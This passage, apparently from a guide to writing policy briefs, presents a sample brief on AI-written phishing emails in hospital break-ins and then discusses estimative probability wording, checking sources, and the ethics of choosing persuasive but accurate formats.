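> Criminals are using AI in some break-ins to hospital computer systems, mostly to write emails that trick staff into giving away passwords. One security company found signs of AI in 33 of the 300 hospital break-ins it investigated in 2025, up from 8 of 160 in 2024. Some of this increase may come from better detection, because the company did not check every case for AI until July 2025. We think there is about a 70% chance that the company will find signs of AI in a larger share of its cases in 2027 than in 2025. We base this on two years of data from one company's clients, and figures from a second company could change our minds. A break-in can force a hospital to cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. We found no count of the patients harmed, and we do not know how many of the break-ins would have failed without AI. Congress should require hospitals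 to report break-ins and any signs of AI. This would cost about $8,000 a year per hospital, or $38 million in total, according to a hospital association. We found no evidence on how many break-ins it would prevent. The main benefit would be a national count showing whether the problem is growing.

The first paragraph reports what investigators found, and the second separates the forecast from its basis. An author who prefers a phrase could write "likely (about 70%)". That would suit security specialists because, for reports on cyber threats, CIS's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* lists the same probability bands as ODNI. The third paragraph gives as much space to patients as to the budget. The justification for the recommendation has also changed from preventing billions in losses to finding out how large the problem is, which is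 all the evidence supports.

The rewrite is more than three times as long as the draft. An author with less space should cut the forecast first, since the recommendation doesn't depend on it, and keep the totals of 300 and 160.

A second reader may make the checks more reliable. Among American intelligence evaluators, two raters agree on an evaluation of each report and a third checks it, according to van Gelder (2019), who criticises their rating scale. A small office could have two people trace the numbers separately and compare results. A language model with web search could do some of the tracing, such as checking whether a cited source exists, but a person still has to decide whether the source supports the claim.

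### The ethics of persuasive form

Suppose the hospital author later finds good evidence that reporting works. She knows that officials respond better to a 25% fall than to the same fall stated as 1.5 percentage points. Both descriptions are true. May she choose the more persuasive one, knowing that it would be just as persuasive if the study were bad?

One argument in favour is that she has to choose some format, and none is neutral. An aide who associates technical style with sound work will trust a plainly worded brief less. If the rule would protect patients, her restraint would harm them.

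Her opponents' behaviour strengthens this argument. In the earlier example, 80% of sound claims and 40% of unsound ones are in technical form, so technical form doubles the odds that a claim is sound. If careful authors gave it up and only 20% of sound claims were in technical form, it would halve the odds instead. Readers who noticed the change would learn to distrust technical form. Until then, they would keep doubling the odds for technical claims, even though most of those claims would now be unsound, and careful authors would lose votes.

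But a rule that allowed persuasive cues only to authors with good evidence would in practice allow them to everyone, because almost every author thinks her own evidence is sound. Officials were badly overconfident when they estimated probabilities, and there is little reason to expect advocates to judge their own work better.

Good evidence also justifies only so much confidence. If a study makes it 70% likely that reporting works, a format that leaves a legislator 90% sure has misled her, even if reporting turns out to work. She would probably object if she learned why the author chose that format, and she might distrust the author's next brief. Her distrust can spread to other people who work on AI risk, since few officials can tell one group's methods from another's.

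Some institutions avoid the problem by refusing to advocate. ODNI forbids analysts to shape their assessments to support a policy. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Someone writing a policy brief can't do the same, because recommending action is part of the job.

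An author can test a persuasive feature by asking whether someone with weak evidence could truthfully use it too. Anyone can add an equation, a decimal place or the word "orchestration", but someone who ran 40 tries on one model cannot truthfully write that two laboratories found the same result in 4,000 tries on ten. An author with sound evidence may put features of the second kind in her first sentence, because they give the reader a reason to be persuaded. When two formats are equally accurate, she can give both, as in "evictions fell from 6% to 4.5%, a drop of a quarter". This keeps the persuasive figure and lets the reader see how large the change was.

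This won't always be enough to persuade policymakers. Local officials gave little weight to a study's size or method, so a brief that is honest about the quality of its evidence may persuade them less than one that reports a large effect from a poor study. It is therefore reasonable to worry that plain, hedged briefs will lose to confident ones, though the risk is greater with some hedges than others. In the experiments on trust, a numerical range reduced trust in an author little or not at all, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more.

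Authors can also hedge too much. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. "Investigators found signs of AI in 33 of 300 break-ins" is a record of what happened and needs no "may" or "suggests". If authors save such words for the forecast and the claim about cause, the brief will sound more confident, and readers will be able to tell which parts are in doubt.
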